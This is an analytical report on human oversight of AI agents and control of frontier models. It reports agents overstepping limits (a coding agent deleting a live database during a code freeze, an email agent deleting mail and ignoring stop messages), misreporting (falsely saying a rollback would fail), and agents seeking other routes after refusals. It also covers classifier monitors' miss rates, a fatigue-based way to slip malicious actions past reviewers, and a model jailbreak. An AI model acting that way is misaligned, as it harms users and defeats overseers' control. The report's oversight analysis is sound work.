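Putting a person in charge of oversight also affects who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

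A policy log could lead investigators to blame a reviewer for a mistake that was partly due to workload. Suppose a refund agent sends one clerk 400 requests a day and the clerk approves a fraudulent one. The log will contain the clerk's name, but not the name of the manager who decided one clerk could handle 400. The log would be fairer and more useful to investigators if it also recorded how many requests the clerk had already handled that day and how long the fraudulent one had been open.

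### Automation bias

Green relies heavily on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

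| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The figures may not carry over to hospitals, because no patient depended on the answers and a real product would probably make fewer mistakes. Rarer mistakes could be easier to miss, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera that found a smaller effect across several medical tasks, with wrong advice from software making a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

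Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four asked experts to do tasks from their own field, while many of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped with referrals to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not just copy the chatbot's assessments, though it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong one.

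The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An expert with time and a personal stake may therefore review well, but people who approve an agent's actions all day often lack both the time and the information to do so.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence from everyday use, since they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of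 work by the agent, typically 45 seconds long.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

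The same study sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, where a mistake is probably harder to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's staff could not check the data by hand for privacy reasons.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when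 the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the prompts were deliberately easy to judge.

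Real prompts are often much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. People do object when they can understand what they are approving. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

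Even someone who is paying attention may miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that made a test fail, but they often missed those that caused no visible failure, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the mistake, and others misread evidence of it.

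Long reliance on agents may make people worse at overseeing them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines do more of the work. Theirs is a position paper, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial tasks, so nobody knows how fast these skills fade in real jobs.

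### Agents that outran their operators

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

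The freeze was only an instruction to the model, which still had permission to delete live data. The rollback was a real control, but Lemkin might not have used it if he had believed the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which is a better safeguard than a firmer instruction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to wait for approval before acting. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and when the agent condensed its earlier conversation to make room, it lost the instruction to wait and began deleting emails. Yue sent messages from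 a phone telling it to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it from there.

Yue had an approval rule and a way to send commands remotely, but both depended on the agent remembering or obeying a message. Some models have also failed to follow stop instructions in laboratory tests. A remote switch that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked even if the agent forgot or disobeyed. The test inbox gave false reassurance because it was too small to trigger the fault.

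Trained people were ready to help Waymo's driverless taxis, but too many cars needed them at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but according to Waymo, a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and later said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

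Suppose a team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally gets 20. If a blackout raises that to 120, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another 20 minutes. A company that staffs for the average day will be short of people in the emergencies they are there for. Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, so it makes more sense to let one person answer the same question for many cars at once.

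### Stop procedures that failed

On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading, roughly $10 million a minute. In a later order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, traced the fault to a reused flag. The flag had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2012 Knight used the same flag to turn on new code, but a technician forgot to install that code on one of eight servers.

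When trading began, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept trading. Knight received 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades trying to fill them.

Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. The company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. It also had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the old function start on those servers too. Rolling back is usually a safe first step, but here the old and new code used the same flag for different purposes. Cutting the router's connection to the market would have stopped the trading without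 anyone having to find the fault.

Cloudflare had a kill switch, but using it caused an outage on 5 December 2025. According to the company, engineers were gradually introducing protection against a flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned it off through a system that updates Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule that ran the testing tool, but later code crashed when it tried to use the rule's missing result. Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before.

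The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Automatic alerts went off within about three minutes, but reversing the change took roughly another twenty. Cloudflare had rolled out the protection itself gradually but applied the kill switch instantly. An emergency stop often has to take effect everywhere at once, but turning off a testing tool was not an emergency, and the engineers could have tried it on a few servers first.

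### Triggers that act without a person

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew to billions of dollars. An automatic trigger could have acted on the limit within seconds, like the trigger for the online shop's wrong refunds.

Most evidence on automatic triggers for AI comes from simulations and developers' own tests. In the robot simulation by Qin and colleagues, live monitoring greatly reduced the number of unsafe tasks that continued, and 90.7% of attempts to recover from a fault succeeded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a trigger in a real product. In this mode, Claude Code reads and edits files within the project without a check, but a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages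 and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags, and this cut the rate to 0.4%. But it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

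When Anthropic ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. A reviewer who saw only the few cases with uncertain classifications might add more, but Anthropic did not test this.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in ordinary use. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

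An automatic reviewer also takes some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Auto mode, however, lets users add their own rules. It also goes back to asking for approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which stops an agent from trying one forbidden route after another.

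### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

Another way to relieve reviewers is to ask them only about actions that would be hard to reverse. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for an agent that helps a bank's security team. The agent could look up a suspicious address on its own. An analyst would have to countersign before it took a reversible step to contain an attack. A named person would have to approve any action that would affect customers or be hard to undo, and record a reason. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it in operation.

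People would have far fewer actions to review if they checked only the irreversible ones, which appeared to make up just 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions sampled by Anthropic. Simple technical limits may also reduce the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach, cut these prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should let people give each one more attention, but this figure does not show that they then make better decisions.

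Deciding which actions are irreversible can also be difficult. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action. It also found that agents look for another route after a user refuses permission, which can defeat the purpose of the refusal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A reviewer therefore needs to see both the command and what it would complete.

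### Reviewer workload as a safety measure

*VeriWeave Govern* treats reviewers' capacity as part of the control system. It recommends tracking how many harmless cases go to review, how long cases wait, how much work each reviewer has and why the same kinds of case keep coming back. A company would then treat a growing queue as a safety problem.

The paper's test shows that a cautious policy can waste reviewers' time. Two human annotators judged 150 invented cases and agreed that 80 should go ahead, 20 needed review and 50 should be blocked. VeriWeave allowed nothing that they would have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to review, so 30 of the 50 cases in its review queue did not need review. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same cases, also allowed nothing it should have stopped. It sent only one harmless case to review, but it also sent three that it should have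 blocked. The test did not measure how the extra work affected reviewers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models that effect. Let *C* be the number of cases a reviewer can handle before tiring, and *n* the number seen so far. The chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, 60% at the 45th case and 20% from the 65th on. Turan applied these catch rates to 125 mostly difficult agent actions. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, including those that skipped review.

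An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. If a policy sends 88% of routine actions to review, 50 routine actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh after 50, and the attacker needs about 100 before the chance of approval starts to rise.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, which supports the general idea. But they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, whereas Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, so shorter queues would not be enough on their own. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and making sure they keep practising the underlying work.

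A company can check whether any of this helps by planting harmless test cases among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the catch rate falls after the fortieth case of a shift, the company has a reason to end the shift there. Such results are also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

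## Who should decide on access and shutdown?

In most of the failures described so far, whoever ran the system could also decide to stop it. Knight Capital could cut its own connection to the market, and Summer Yue could run to the computer. The decision is harder when one model serves hundreds of millions of people, because stopping it hurts customers who did nothing wrong, while leaving it on may hurt people who have never used it. Five parties could hold the power to open access or shut a model down.

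| Holder | Information | Speed | Incentives | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees all traffic on its own servers | Minutes | Loses revenue from a stop, and reputation from a disaster | Answers to owners and courts, not to everyone affected |
| Deployer | Knows its product and customers | Minutes, for its own product | Wants the service to continue, but hears the complaints | Contracts with its customers |
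| User | Knows the purpose of a request | Immediate, for their own use | Wants an answer, whether honest or not | Strong over their own affairs only |
| Independent body | Can compare several companies' models | Days or weeks | Has no sales to lose, but needs funding | Depends on its mandate and on publishing its methods |
| State | Has intelligence on attackers | Hours in an emergency, years for a law | Public safety, but also political rivalry | Elected, if it follows the law and gives reasons |

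Suppose someone finds a trick that makes a hosted model write attacks on banking software. The developer can see the same odd wording from forty accounts and block it. A bank that has built the model into a tool for its programmers can't see those accounts, but it knows the tool never needs to write attacks and can turn that function off without affecting anyone else. A tester can find out whether the same trick works on rival models. The state may know that a foreign group is already using it, and can order a shutdown that the developer would rather avoid.

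People usually object to leaving the decision to developers because stopping a system costs them money at once, while much of the harm it prevents would have affected other people. The leading developers accept this objection in principle. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* describes a June 2026 strategy paper in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety and called for mandatory testing before release. The Decoder noted that this would also favour large, well-funded companies. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legally defined process. The two companies disagree with the US government mainly about how it should use such a power.

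### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and works with officials to choose those partners. These provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

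The NSA probably knows more about attackers than any AI company does, so it makes sense to have the agency judge technical questions. Giving officials a say in who gets early access is riskier. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that they could use that power against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company had sued.

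### Three days from launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On Thursday Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of cloud computing, told senior officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

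Accounts of the next day differ. Officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. A source close to Anthropic said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

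At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model without a licence. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the export controls, mostly anonymously. They claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding and said the government had lost trust in the company. Several sources said officials had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group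 linked to China of using the same method. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic's manner on the phone does not show that the model was dangerous, though it may have given officials reason to doubt the company's assurances. Calling the launch a test of the executive order is also odd, since the framework did not yet exist and agencies had used only ten of their 60 days.

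### How dangerous the bypass was

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

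Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he says almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The officials quoted by Fox Business offered no test results to support their claim that the bypass had unlocked everything.

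The government's case for shutting down Fable 5 was strongest on the first evening. Officials had known about the bypass for about a day, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. If those safeguards had failed completely, even a weekend's delay might have been harmful. This risk supports a short emergency order to stop the model before diagnosing the problem, but not a long one, because the evidence improves every day. Anthropic said on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. A government laboratory could have checked that claim quickly, yet Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days.

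### Doubts about the legal basis

Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. It did not explain which of these uses the models made possible.

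It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive answers, not the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished software, which people can also take apart and copy. A company that sued on 23 June made a similar argument.

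The executive order's promise not to create a licence gave developers little protection, since Commerce imposed one ten days later under a different law. A congressional letter of 18 June asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

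### How a narrow order stopped everyone

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut off their access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because a German with permanent residence in Texas could lawfully use Fable 5, while a German visiting on business could not.

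Many requests also don't come from a person signing in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that internal tools and autonomous agents can pass people's requests to a restricted model through the API. For example, a company in Ohio might have 200 programmers, 12 of them foreign nationals, whose coding tool reaches Fable 5 through one shared key. Anthropic would see only the key, so it would have to either allow all the requests and possibly break the order by serving the 12 foreign nationals, or block them all and cut off the 188 people who are entitled to use the model.

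Only the employer knows which programmer made each request. Controlling access person by person would therefore require the employer to verify each programmer's citizenship or residence status and attach it to every request in a form that Anthropic could trust. Cloud companies that resell the model would have to do the same, and agents would have to pass the status along whenever they handed work to one another. This system would take a long time to build and require proof of status from a very large number of people.

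It would have been easier to restrict what the model could be used for than to restrict users by nationality. The concern was about cybersecurity, so Anthropic could have sent every request involving program code to Opus 4.8 while the government examined the report. This would have been crude and annoying for programmers, but translators and accountants would not have noticed. Officials who distrusted Anthropic's classifiers might still have accepted it, because a rule that blocks all code is much easier to check than one that has to recognise dangerous code.

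Deployers could limit the disruption if they had prepared. Opus 4.8 stayed available, so a company could switch to it if its contracts and data rules allowed the change. A company whose software automatically adopted the newest model might have depended on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to record when access to a model stopped and which model replaced it. A policy log with a field for the model version would record this automatically.

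### The terms of Fable 5's return

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). His department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

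Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which blocks the reported method almost every time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement, but even a small increase adds up. If programmers send ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocks one more in every thousand, it blocks another 10,000 harmless requests daily.

The new classifier probably did more to end the dispute than to stop attackers. It may add very little security because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests.

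### A scale for judging jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic called the bypass narrow, officials called it total, and there was no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. In an early draft, assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and rate it from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

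| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second attempt |
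| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The total gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

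Amazon's method would also score CJS-0 going by Anthropic's evidence, but near the top of the scale if officials were right that it unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do. Applying the scale wouldn't settle who was right, but it would lead both sides to ask whether other available models can do the same thing, which testers can check. That question would have been a much better subject for the calls on 12 June than whether the company was being cooperative.

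Anthropic promises to start deploying protections immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, but no level on the draft scale would by itself justify a government order. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to find the capability gain small. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help if the first score is too low, so it would be better for an outside laboratory to set it. The baseline also moves, as it does with marginal risk, so a jailbreak that would be critical today may score zero next year even though it could do just as much harm.

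### About twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. The company had delayed the full launch at the government's request.

Officials argue that early access lets them identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model spreads. This is reasonable, because a developer can't easily judge what a foreign army would do with its product. OpenAI said Sol had not crossed the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking. But it conceded the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

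OpenAI accepted the limits as a temporary step but said such a process should not become the long-term default, since it kept the model from developers, businesses and security teams who could benefit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing, but in a post quoted by TechCentral he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Altman's distinction is a good one, because officials can test a model thoroughly without deciding who else may use it. They have a better claim to a say over access if the aim is to give defenders a head start, since the government may know which power companies and telephone networks most need one. Even then, the government could publish criteria and let any organisation that met them apply. OpenAI did not name the 20 customers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had chosen them for their importance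 or their connections. By late November anyone could use Sol with standard safeguards.

### The framework nobody can read

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the models must stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who has access.

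Companies at the August meeting could not photograph the final text and have had to rely partly on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. Smaller companies were worse off, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

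There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them, or attackers could learn from them. A secret procedure is much harder to justify, because a company can't follow or challenge rules it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply them equally. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for the White House's testing framework to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

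Even a published version of the framework would leave large gaps. Companies take part voluntarily and open models are excluded, so the framework does not cover the strongest open models from China. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

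On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with Trump that leaves most control with the companies. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), the accord contains no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will be reluctant to lose them as clients.

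The signatories have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date.

### Access tiers run by regulators

In a proposal published in autumn 2026, Toh and Jain suggest that an independent body assign each AI model to an access tier by certifying it against published tests. Companies and politicians would not decide on access case by case. The tiers run from open models for learning to frontier models for vetted organisations only. National AI safety institutes would certify models in their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the IETF does for internet protocols. Toh and Jain prefer this to letting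 developers assign the tiers themselves, which is fast but unverified, or having regulators set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and imprecise.

The developer would declare what a model is for and submit evidence that it is safe, and the regulator would audit both. A harmless purpose could not lower the tier, so a homework tutor that could also work unsupervised for days with control over outside accounts would still belong near the top. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so a model with easily removed safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or go up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. With such criteria published, Anthropic would have known before 9 June what it had to show, and officials would have known what to check.

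Vetting users may be the hardest part. Anthropic expects many organisations to need strong defensive tools. If 200,000 of them applied and each application took four hours, the regulator would need about 440 person-years to review them all. The US testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, enough for perhaps 50 people. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

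The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. It has had no permanent head since the last one resigned, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. A regulator in this position would have found it very hard to contradict the Commerce Department in June.

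A body that takes weeks to certify a model can't deal with an emergency on a Friday evening. The developer can act fastest, but someone needs the power to overrule it if it refuses to act. One solution would be to let the state order an immediate stop that lapses after, say, three days. To extend it, officials would have to publish their reasons and a finding from independent testers that the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Under this rule, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but by the following Monday it would have needed evidence to keep the model offline.

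## What laws and standards require

The US government stopped Fable 5 with export rules designed for other purposes. The European Union has a law designed for AI, the AI Act of 2024. It requires logs, human oversight and a stop control for some systems, and it lets officials restrict a model or have it withdrawn. But many of these duties do not apply yet, and none requires a company to release a system in stages.

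### Logs and stop controls in the AI Act

The duties on logs and oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as sorting job applications, evaluating students or helping to run a water supply. Others are high-risk because they are part of products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. A shop's refund agent is probably in neither group, so the shop could run it without meeting these duties.

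Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of Article 12, under which a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

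For other systems, the developer must decide which events are relevant. A hiring tool's log might show that it rejected an applicant at 10:14 but not which version of the screening rule it applied. A regulator could argue that such a log doesn't provide enough traceability, but Article 12 doesn't mention policy versions, reasons or tamper-evidence, so a full policy log would go well beyond the article's wording.

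Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as one on data protection, sets a different period. Regulators can demand the developer's logs if they give reasons. Six months is short compared with the ten years that developers must keep technical documentation. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 hacking incident, and a fault in a hiring tool could easily stay hidden as long.

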